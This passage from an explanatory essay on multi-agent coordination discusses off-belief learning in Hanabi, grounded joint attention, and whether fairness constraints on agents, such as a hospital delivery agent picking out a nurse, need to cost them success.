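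Off-belief learning did much better without any human data. In its basic form, an agent interprets its partner's earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only its literal meaning. The technician could not work out from "the nurse" alone which of two people to approach, so the hospital agent would have to add something the technician could see. The tested version repeated the training several times, each time building on the last, which may have reintroduced some conventions.

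The agent that learned from all the human games scored about a point and a half more than the agent trained with off-belief learning. By this one measure, not learning people's conventions lowered the score only slightly. The gap may be even smaller with real people, because the higher-scoring agent and its test partners had learned from the same games. However, Hanabi conventions are not social stereotypes, and the game gives players a fixed set of clear hints that a hospital agent may not have.

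Removing conventions also leaves open what partners should use instead. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) raises this problem for situations where several possible targets look equally good, and proposes that agents coordinate on what they are both paying attention to. A hospital agent could do something similar by highlighting the nurse on a live picture of the desk. This would require a camera, which the people at the desk might not want.

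### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Some results suggest that making agents fairer need not make them less successful. Fairness and success improved together in the experiments by Gopinadh and colleagues and by Chakraborty and colleagues, and agents in the market of choppers and miners earned more on average without group labels. On this view, stereotypes often waste information that a better-designed system could use.

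However, adding a condition to a maximization problem can never raise the maximum, so if an agent already has the highest possible average success, a fairness rule can only leave it unchanged or lower it. The slow pursuers, for example, needed unequal roles to catch anything. Choi and colleagues also prove that accuracy and fairness trade off in the kind of training they study, although they found little or no loss in their experiments.

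Both arguments can be right, because most real agents aren't as successful as they could be. A learner may have settled on a group label before it learned about individuals, or developers may have combined groups that want different things. Fixing such a problem can help everyone. The mathematical argument applies more strongly when the agent has already used all the available information and has no time to say more.

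In the nurse icon example, making the icon fairer raised success only because the developers had subtracted reward for each stroke. If each delivery brings a pump that a patient is waiting for, they probably subtracted too much. With a small enough deduction, the agent would draw the tool without a penalty, a floor or a worst-off rule.
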